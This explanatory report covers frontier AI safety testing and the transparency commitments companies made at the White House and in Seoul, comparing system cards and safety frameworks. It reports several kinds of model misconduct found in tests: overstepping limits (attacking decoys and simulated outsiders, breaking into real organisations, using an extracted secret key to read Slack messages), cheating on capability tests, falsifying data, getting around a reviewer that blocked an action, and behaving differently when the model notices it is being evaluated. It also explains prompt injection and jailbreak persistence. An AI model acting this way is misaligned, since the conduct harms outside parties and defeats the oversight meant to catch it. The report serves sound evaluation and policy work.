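
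This is the best public evidence on how much models help novices with laboratory work, but it is weak evidence about the danger in late 2026 because the companies have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. The safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) were off, which makes the test more demanding, but a determined attacker might still have got more out of the models. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

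The trial suggests that written tests overestimate what a novice can do with a model's help. Models in 2025 already outperformed experts on some biology tests, but few novices completed the laboratory work with their help. Overestimating is the safer error for thresholds that trigger precautions, such as OpenAI's. Laboratory trials are also too slow to replace written tests. This one finished in August 2025, and its results came out the following February.

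### Do the safeguards hold?

Most safeguard tests consist of trying to get around the safeguards. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested so far, but the effort required varies. For some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. That difference may determine whether an amateur gives up, but a pass-or-fail result would hide it.

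Persistence matters for the same reason. If a model resists 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In one of its tests, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series. The security company Gray Swan also looked at repeated attempts when it tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. According to OpenAI, Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed in 8.5% of cases with Astra, compared with 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

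A model can also learn to resist the particular attacks in a test without becoming much harder to attack in general. To check for this, OpenAI generated half of the prompts in its fixed tests with an attacking program it had not used in training. It ran those tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the public product, so the results cover only one layer of the defence.

### Does the model act against instructions?

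In the third kind of test, the red team gives the model an ordinary job and an opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking problems and planted decoys. Each decoy was an easier target that also contained an answer but was outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked them, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

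UK AISI's own test of Astra, reported in the same system card, had less reassuring results. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, with no real systems within reach. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade internet access more explicitly. OpenAI had warned that finding no attacks on its decoys did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary, and UK AISI's test found cases where it did not. The clearer rule greatly reduced the malicious behavior, but a company cannot write a rule for every boundary it wants a model to respect.

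These results are hard to interpret because models often notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching. But Astra may also have attacked the simulated outsiders because it had worked out that they were not real. UK AISI could not yet say how much this influenced the model, and noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before doing things they were not allowed to do.

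One way to make tests harder for models to recognize is to replay real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to a coding agent and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last part of each. Its monitoring system found serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its attempts, much less often than in Apollo's tests but far more often than in the original work (0.76%).

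Misconduct by a model can also ruin a capability test, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer, that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied.

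### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 some red-teaming caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and it later temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. Also in July, OpenAI agents working on difficult hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company intended its models to attack anyone outside the test.

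The obvious precaution is to cut tests off from the internet. Irregular ran its tests of Astra without public internet access, OpenAI used a version of one hacking test that stays offline throughout, and UK AISI had other models simulate the responses of the computers that Astra seemed to be attacking. But a more artificial setting is easier for a model to recognise, and Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in UK AISI's simulation. Testers thus have to give up some realism for safety, and the loss matters most in tests of how a model behaves when the consequences seem real to it.

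### What outside testers need

Outside testers need enough time, a version of the model without its filters, some of the company's internal results, and the freedom to publish, but in 2024 many had none of these. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended the accounts of good-faith researchers. They asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend such researchers. They added that rigorous testing often requires access to the model both before and after its safety training, in versions that stay fixed during the study.

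By 2026, the testers companies invited were getting much more access than that, though the amount varied. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model and a version without safeguards, could read the model's unedited reasoning, and learned about incidents inside OpenAI in which the model had misbehaved. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received two versions of Astra suited to measuring capability, one of them helpful-only, and two with safeguards on. That is more than the White House or Seoul commitments promise.

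Apollo had only three days to test a nearly final version of Astra, and only two of those included high-volume access with the model's reasoning visible. By comparison, OpenAI's own attack on a single browser took 41 hours of running time. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It said the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the testing period was short and the model was aware of being tested. Apollo had not been able to see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

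More days with the finished model would still leave some dangers undetected. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which testers cannot learn by questioning the model. METR makes a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by the model's obvious misbehaviour, since this showed that OpenAI could detect it. If a later model shows less misbehaviour, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection, and an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which.

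The freedom to publish is the most disputed of the four. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications in early October, a few weeks after both publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

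The terms improved soon afterwards for some evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026), six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Other testers may not get access to a model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) reports that, according to UK AISI in September,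 no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, despite the institute's voluntary agreements with major developers.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors. Apollo, which had three days with Astra, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine finished models and models still in training, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give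 the same employee-level access that Anthropic had promised.

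## What must companies publish?

The commitments call for system cards about models and safety frameworks about companies. A system card might report that a model scored 56% on a virology test. The framework should explain what kind of result would worry the company, who would decide what to do about it, and what their options would be. The White House signatories promised only reports on models, while the Seoul signatories promised both.

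### Reports on models

In commitment 6, companies promise to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Under the White House text, each report should include:

1. the safety evaluations the company conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them;
2. significant limitations in performance that affect what the model is suitable for;
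3. a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
4. the results of adversarial testing that the company did to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

The commitment's heading adds the model's capabilities and its "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and commitment 1 adds the company's red-teaming and safety procedures. The companies "commit" to publishing the reports but agree only that the reports "should" include four items, so leaving one out is a less clear breach than publishing nothing. They also promise red-teaming for "major" releases and reports for "significant" ones without defining either word, so it is unclear whether every model that needs red-teaming also needs a report.

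The Seoul promise on models is much shorter. In AGORA's copy of the text, companies promise to report capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. This repeats most of the White House heading but covers only one of the four items under it, limitations. A company that signed only in Seoul, such as xAI or Mistral, could arguably keep this promise by publishing a page on what its model does well, where it fails and what not to use it for, with no test results. Paragraph VII partly fills this gap because it commits companies to being open about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, which include assessing risks before deployment. But they can use any format and don't have to report on each model separately.

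Neither group of companies promised to publish its model reports by a particular date. The best argument that a report is due at release is that the company should already have the results of its tests of whether the model is fit to deploy, and that people start relying on a model on its first day. OpenAI accepted this timing for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, an update OpenAI published before the release, promised more details of the company's testing in the system card at launch, and OpenAI published the card that day.

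The texts also don't specify whether a release counts if the company calls it "experimental" or a "preview". The company could argue that the model is unfinished and that a report should describe the final version. This is reasonable if a few selected testers are using the model and the company can warn each of them. But it is a poor excuse if anyone can sign up, because the label doesn't make the model less useful to someone who wants help with a weapon.

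A report can also change after publication. By 29 September, OpenAI had logged changes to the Astra card on three dates. It corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, expanded its warnings about the limits of its alignment tests, and removed a chart it considered confusing. It also added an appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Readers can see from the dated log that the card has changed since launch, but the commitments don't require companies to keep such a log.

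A system card sometimes relies on an earlier one, so readers need both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Relying on the earlier assessment avoids repeating work, but any mistake in it carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.

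Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which none of the commitments requires. In a risk report, Anthropic argues for a conclusion, whereas a system card mostly presents test results. Critics can dispute an argument step by step, which is harder with a long list of scores. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, is "very low but not negligible". It committed to writing such reports for all future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5.

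### Safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories did set a deadline for their frameworks, the French summit of February 2025. The numbered paragraphs determine what belongs in them.

In paragraph II, companies promise to explain how they chose their thresholds, to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and to monitor how close each model is to a threshold. The thresholds should also fit international agreements that the company's home government has joined. A company may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one.

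The safeguards in paragraph III range from changing the model's behaviour to protecting its weights. Under paragraph IV, a company may continue developing or deploying a model that reaches a threshold only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards will stay below the threshold.

This wording fits risk thresholds better than capability thresholds, which most companies use. Filters can reduce the risk that someone uses a model to make a weapon, but they don't remove the model's underlying capability. So in practice, when a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have safeguards in place, and it judges whether they are good enough. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it needs such safeguards during development too.

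In paragraph VI, a company promises to assign roles and resources and to keep its internal governance under review. In paragraph VIII, it promises to explain how outsiders help assess the risks of its models, judge whether its framework is adequate, and check whether it follows the framework. A company can involve outsiders heavily in testing its models without letting any of them check whether it follows its framework.

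METR compared the twelve frameworks available in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of the elements it looked for correspond roughly to the Seoul paragraphs.

| Seoul paragraph | Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| II | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| III | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| III | Security for model weights | 11 |
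| IV | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| IV | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| VI and VIII | Internal and external accountability | 12 |

Companies were more willing to describe safeguards than to specify when they would stop deploying or developing a model. Only six frameworks contain conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting either. These counts show only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence about stopping may count as much as a strict rule.

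The frameworks also cover different dangers, since the signatories never defined "severe". Meta and G42 cover cyberattacks and biological threats, and Meta also covers chemical ones. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and models that act against their makers' intentions. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but not biological weapons. Its framework contains little planning for large-scale disasters.

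Two companies' thresholds for the same danger may not be comparable, because one company's "High" can overlap with another's "Critical". OpenAI's High level for biology concerns help to novices, whom the company defines as people with basic technical training. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives meaningful help with a known threat to someone with, for example, a science education, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill.

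A company's thresholds also depend on what it compares its models with. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not rise as competitors release better models. Meta's thresholds depend on how far frontier AI would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a competitor's model already offers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model adds nothing unique, but it could also read "uniquely" as comparing AI with other means.

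Readers also need to know which version of a framework a system card applies. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy narrowed its description of a dangerous model in the category of novel biological and chemical weapons. Previously the model had to "significantly help threat actors", but now it has to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. He notes that the new standard is harder to meet, and that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card. Someone who read only the card could easily miss that the standard had changed.

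### The OECD questionnaire

Companies can also publish this kind of information through the OECD's reporting framework for the G7 code, a questionnaire in seven parts. The parts cover risk evaluation, risk management and information security, reporting on advanced systems, internal governance and incidents, the marking of AI-made content, investment in safety research, and work that serves wider human interests. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025.

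The questionnaire's main advantage is that companies answer the same questions, so readers can compare, for example, how two companies handle incidents. Safety frameworks are harder to compare because they differ in structure and vocabulary. But the questionnaire is mostly about the organisation, so the answers can't replace a system card. A company can describe a thorough testing process without revealing how any model performed.

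### An example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so its documents on Astra can be compared with both. The table below covers the system card and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which METR examined in December 2025.

| Clause | Astra system card | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| White House 6: safety evaluations | Met: dozens of tests | Does not apply |
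| White House 6: significant limitations | Met in part: mostly on deliberately hard cases | Does not apply |
| White House 6: societal effects | Met in part: covers teenagers, self-harm and emotional reliance, but has no section on fairness or bias | Does not apply |
| White House 6: adversarial testing | Met: internal and external results | Does not apply |
| White House 6 and Seoul: suitable and unsuitable uses | Met in part: limits on biology and hacking, but no general list | Does not apply |
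| White House 1: red-teaming procedures | Met: methods and testers' access | Does not apply |
| Seoul II: thresholds | Met in part: pass marks explained for biology but not for AI self-improvement | Met: High and Critical levels, derived from threat models |
| Seoul III: safeguards | Met: several layers, from training to account bans | Met |
| Seoul IV: response to a crossed threshold | Met in part: safeguards judged sufficient, but no estimate of the remaining risk | Met: conditions for halting deployment and development |
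| Seoul VI: roles and resources | Met in part: names the decision-makers and gives one figure for computing power | Met for roles: an internal advisory group approves threat models |
| Seoul VIII: outsiders who assess risks | Met: several named organisations | Met in part: plans for outside oversight |
| Seoul VIII: outsiders who check adherence | Unanswered | Met in part: plans for outside oversight |

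The clearest gap in the card is fairness and bias, the only two examples of societal risks that the White House commitment gives. OpenAI could reply that these are only examples, and that teenagers' safety is also a societal risk. The card covers whether Astra responds safely to hateful requests, but a firm that wants to use Astra to screen job applicants would not learn whether Astra treats applicants equally.

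The information on limitations is extensive but hard for an ordinary user to apply. OpenAI tests Astra's accuracy on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and warns that error rates in these conversations are much higher than in normal use. A reader learns that Astra makes fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how often to expect one. The examples of misconduct are more helpful, and one shows the danger of giving the model access to company systems. In a replayed coding task, a user had asked for an investigation of duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

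On paragraph IV, OpenAI explains that its Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report on safeguards to make a recommendation, and that the company's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient. The card includes a public summary of that report but no estimate of how likely a serious attack still is. Such an estimate would be very uncertain, but without one, an outsider can't tell how much risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

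OpenAI also gives a rare figure for resources. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 23 years. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI doesn't name them or say how long they had, so their result is harder to weigh than Apollo's, which was reported with the length of Apollo's access.

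Many people will read only a summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the card, makes seven points, including the unfavourable finding that Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect from its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But it omits UK AISI's finding that Astra attacked simulated outsiders, while noting that the model is better at staying within its authorised scope. Both are true, so a reader who sees only the point about scope will think the evidence more reassuring than it is.

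The commitments set no minimum level of detail, so how much is enough is a matter of opinion. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's system card for that earlier model "stingy" compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. Longer cards give specialists more to check, but they don't necessarily help the users whom commitment 6 is supposed to inform.

### How to judge a reported test

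To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the task, the model version, how much effort the testers made, how well humans do on the task, and what result would have counted as passing. Omitting any of these can lead the reader to misinterpret the score.

The task matters because the answers may be in a model's training data. ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's hacking tests, consists of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had probably seen old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

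Small changes to a test can also affect the results. One of OpenAI's alignment tests measures how often a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has just blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs of the original test and 7.3% of runs of a slightly updated version later that month. If the two figures had come from different models, a reader might have concluded that one was better behaved.

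The version of the model matters most when a company sells the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a low score for Fable on a biology test would be little evidence about Mythos.

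The way refusals are counted can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. In OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 55.8% on the virology test, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct, which implies that it refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio, which also tested Astra on virology, leaves refused questions out. Applying that method to OpenAI's figures would give 55.8 out of 92.7, or about 60%. A reader who compares OpenAI's adjusted score with SecureBio's could mistake the effect of different scoring methods for a difference in ability.

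Effort includes the number of attempts. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges in a reverse-engineering test (working out how a program functions without its source code), but it had four attempts at each, and one success was enough. A model with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 94% under this rule. Counting the best of several attempts makes sense for measuring danger, but a user who wants to know whether the model will get a job right the first time needs the single-attempt score.

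A human baseline shows whether a score is impressive, but it may come from only a few people. On the virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, so Astra's 55.8% is far above a typical specialist's score. On the test of unpublished laboratory protocols, OpenAI had only 12 experts, so its 80th-percentile pass mark depends heavily on the scores of about three or four people. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI used the experts' most common answer to each question, which is usually a harder standard than a typical individual's score because the group can outvote one member's mistake.

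Companies are often least clear about the rule for passing. OpenAI published pass marks for its four tests of whether a model can help novices, but didn't say how many a model must pass to count as High. Astra passed three with refusals counted as correct. By OpenAI's reported scores, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each passed two, and Sol fell short on a third test by less than one question out of 60. OpenAI cautiously treated all three models as High, so the missing rule did little harm.

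Disclosure matters more when a company decides that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI concluded that Astra does not reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In one of the tests behind that conclusion, Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI describes this result as below its indicative threshold but does not state the threshold when discussing it, so readers can't tell how close Astra came.

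A pass mark is also more credible if the company publishes it before testing the model. In the Astra card, OpenAI introduced three new biology tests for the Critical level and published the pass marks together with Astra's scores. It consulted outside experts on the marks, but readers can't verify that it set them before seeing the results. Publishing the marks for the next model in advance would remove that doubt.

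## What may companies keep secret?

Companies deliberately leave some information out of system cards, and the commitments allow this within limits. In paragraph VII, the Seoul signatories promise to be open with the public about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except where openness would, in AGORA's copy of the text, "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate" to its benefit to society. They add that they should still share the withheld information with "trusted actors".

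### The wording of the exemption

The exemption begins "except insofar as", so it covers only the harmful part of a disclosure. If one page of a report would help someone make a toxin, the company may remove that page but has promised to publish the rest.

The word "would" is stricter than "could", since almost any fact about a model could conceivably help someone do harm. Belfield's short paper on the Seoul commitments, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), discusses cases in which publication "might" or "could" increase risk. That looser wording would let companies withhold a good deal more.

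The signatories did not say how serious a risk must be to justify secrecy. They wrote "severe risks" in paragraph II but only "risk" in paragraph VII, so a company could cite the danger of ordinary fraud. In context, they presumably meant risks that AI poses to other people, not a company's own risk of a lawsuit or bad publicity.

The Seoul commitments do not define "sensitive commercial information" either. The nearest legal concept is the trade secret, which *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) describes as already very broad. Information can qualify if a firm treats it as secret, the public doesn't already know it, and it is commercially valuable because competitors don't have it. This can include training data, computing power, test procedures, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. The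 Seoul phrase may be broader still. A company might call a bad safety result commercially sensitive because it would put off customers, even if competitors could not use it.

The balancing test should defeat that argument, because the public has a strong interest in knowing about a result that would alarm customers. The test also favours publication in close cases, because the harm from publishing can slightly outweigh the benefit without being "disproportionate" to it.

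It is less clear whether the balancing test applies to risk as well as to commercial information. For example, a detailed account of how a company tests its filters might help attackers a little but help other developers build much better filters. The company should publish that account if the test applies to risk, but if the test covers only commercial information, the slight help to attackers is enough to justify secrecy.

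Lawyers have competing rules of thumb for whether a closing phrase applies only to the nearest item in a series or to every item. Here, the test probably applies to both risk and commercial information. "Increase risk to a degree" is more natural English than "divulge information to a degree". Also, almost every finding about a dangerous capability increases risk slightly, if only by showing criminals which model to try, so companies could withhold most of the results that matter if they didn't have to weigh that risk against the benefits of disclosure. On the other hand, the governments that announced the commitments might have wanted companies to be strict about information on weapons and to weigh harms against benefits only when disclosure would hurt their profits. Belfield comes close to this view in practice. He calls for weighing costs and benefits when information is commercially sensitive,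 but when full publication could increase risk, he would generally restrict the full information to trusted actors.

### Who decides?

The signatories didn't appoint anyone to apply the test, so each company applies it to itself. Each company has a conflict of interest, because it bears the commercial cost of publishing while others get most of the benefit. It also doesn't have to say that it has left something out, so outsiders can't easily contest the omission.

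Hattingh describes a similar incentive in trade-secret law. Often only a court case settles whether information qualifies as a trade secret, and until then a firm has reason to treat anything arguable as secret. No court rules on claims under the Seoul exemption. In principle, though, the exemption gives companies less room for secrecy than the state transparency bills that Hattingh examined in September 2025, which let developers redact trade secrets without weighing the public interest. He proposed forbidding such redactions when the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. The Seoul signatories had already accepted a version of this limit, since they can't justify secrecy by commercial sensitivity alone.

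### Sharing with trusted actors

The promise to share withheld information is weaker than the promise to publish. Companies "will" provide public transparency, but "should" share further details with trusted actors only "as appropriate". A company that shares nothing could say it did not consider sharing appropriate.

The signatories name only two kinds of trusted actor, a company's home government and a body appointed for the purpose. They define the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI and Anthropic, France for Mistral, and China for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. None of the twenty signatories has its headquarters in Britain, which announced the commitments together with South Korea. The list of trusted actors is open-ended, so an American company may also share information with UK AISI, but it can argue that briefing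 the US government is enough, even if people use its model worldwide.

This arrangement makes it harder to justify keeping commercial information from everyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can disclose sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk if the government can assure them it will keep the information secure. This condition matters because a collection of every developer's secrets would be an obvious target for spies.

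Companies can also share information with one another. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. This is useful when one company discovers a jailbreak that works on everyone's models. But Belfield warns that private exchanges of commercial information between competitors may raise competition law concerns, whereas publishing the information or giving it to a government should not.

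Paragraph VIII, on the role of outsiders, has no exemption, though companies may answer that no outsiders are involved. The promises to publish a safety framework, explain changes of approach and report each model's capabilities and limitations also have no exemption, because they are in the preamble and the exemption covers only paragraphs I to VI.

### The White House limit

The White House commitments of July 2023 allow companies to withhold less. In commitment 6, signatories agree to report evaluations of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". On an ordinary reading, this lets them withhold results that would endanger people, but not results that would merely help a competitor. The text mentions trade secrets only in commitment 3, as a standard for how carefully companies should guard unreleased model weights.

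It is fairer to apply the standard of responsibility to all dangerous findings, although the companies attach it only to evaluations of dangerous capabilities and list "the results of adversarial testing" separately, without any limit. Taken literally, this would let a company withhold its model's score on a virology exam but require it to publish a dangerous recipe that a red team extracted from the model, which the signatories are very unlikely to have meant. Their promise in commitment 1 to disclose red-teaming procedures needs no such limit, because a company can describe who tested a model, for how long and with what tools without publishing the model's answers.

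The September 2023 version makes information sharing, as well as red-teaming, subject to "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies write many of their own contracts, so a company that signs a confidentiality agreement with a testing firm could cite it as a reason not to share the firm's findings with other developers. The White House did not add this qualification to the clause on public reports.

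The lack of a commercial exemption does not oblige the White House signatories to disclose their training data or computing power, because they never promised to publish either. The G7 code, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, also has no exemption in its clause on transparency reports, although its clause on sharing information protects intellectual property.

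### Why companies want secrecy

The most persuasive reason for secrecy is misuse. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed sorting information from biological tests into what companies should tell everyone, what they should tell only trusted experts and what they should keep to themselves. The Forum worried about information hazards (facts that would help someone do harm) and attention hazards (publicity that draws people to a danger they might have overlooked). Under its proposal, companies would share information more widely only when they had high confidence in doing so. This is nearly the reverse of paragraph VII, which makes publication the default.

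Security is a related reason for secrecy. Attackers can use a description of a weakness in a model's safeguards until someone fixes it, so the California report recommends warning those who can fix it before disclosing it more widely. Companies also have good reason not to describe exactly how they guard their model weights, although this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the protection is.

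Competition is also a legitimate reason for secrecy. Hattingh gives the example of a developer that invents a much more efficient way of testing models, which a competitor could copy as soon as it learned the basic idea. Publishing the method might improve safety across the industry, but a company that expects to lose its advantage has less reason to invest in developing the next method.

Companies may also want to withhold test questions because published ones could end up in later models' training data and inflate those models' scores. This reason fits neither ground of the Seoul exemption neatly, though a company could argue that publishing the questions increases risk because a spoiled test might hide a danger. But the argument justifies withholding the questions, not the scores or the scoring method. It would also be more convincing if developers adequately reported how much their training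 data overlaps with their tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies and found that none did.

A common reply to the commercial argument is that some firms publish what others withhold. IBM, which signed both sets of commitments, scored 95 out of 100 on the index and disclosed six items that no other company did. Disclosure is therefore possible, but it could still be expensive for OpenAI. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies are consistently more open, perhaps because their customers ask for documentation.

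A comparison between direct competitors is better evidence. Anthropic disclosed enough to earn all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, as well as some that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions were for rewards for finding AI flaws and the policy on keeping and deleting data. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also credits Anthropic with publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. Hattingh lists system prompts among the things that could be trade secrets. Anthropic has nevertheless remained one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, so a company that claims publishing its system prompts would seriously harm its business should have to explain why its case is different.

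### Four examples

Companies can most easily justify withholding the prompts and answers from biological red-teaming. An accurate answer could help an attacker directly, and a prompt that got past one model's filters might work on another's. Most readers would gain little from seeing this material, because few people can judge whether a laboratory procedure would work. The company should still publish the number of prompts, who wrote them, how it graded the answers and how often the model gave dangerous help.

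McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests with advice from 23 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies. It covers what a test measures, how the company ran it and how the results affected its decisions. The standard suggests that companies can report a lot about tests of dangerous capabilities without publishing dangerous content, although it applies to fixed sets of questions, where the two are easier to separate than in free-form red-teaming. Fuller reports also benefit safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that they let a range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

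Training compute and data are harder cases. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Disclosing it helps outsiders make a rough estimate of how capable the model is likely to be, but it also helps competitors estimate what the training cost. For example, AI21 Labs, which signed neither set of commitments, disclosed in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the training would have taken about 417,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $830,000. By 2025 AI21 no longer disclosed its model's training compute, and Wan and colleagues found that training data and compute were among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

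Paragraph VII applies to these facts only if they bear on how a company carries out paragraphs I to VI, for instance because it uses compute to predict when a model will reach a threshold. If they do, the company could round its compute figure to the nearest power of ten, which would still be useful to the public but reveal less about cost. It could also say whether its data include biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses, without listing every source it paid for. Belfield mentions an allegation that fuller disclosure could reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. That would hurt the company, but it is a poor reason for secrecy under a test based on benefit to society.

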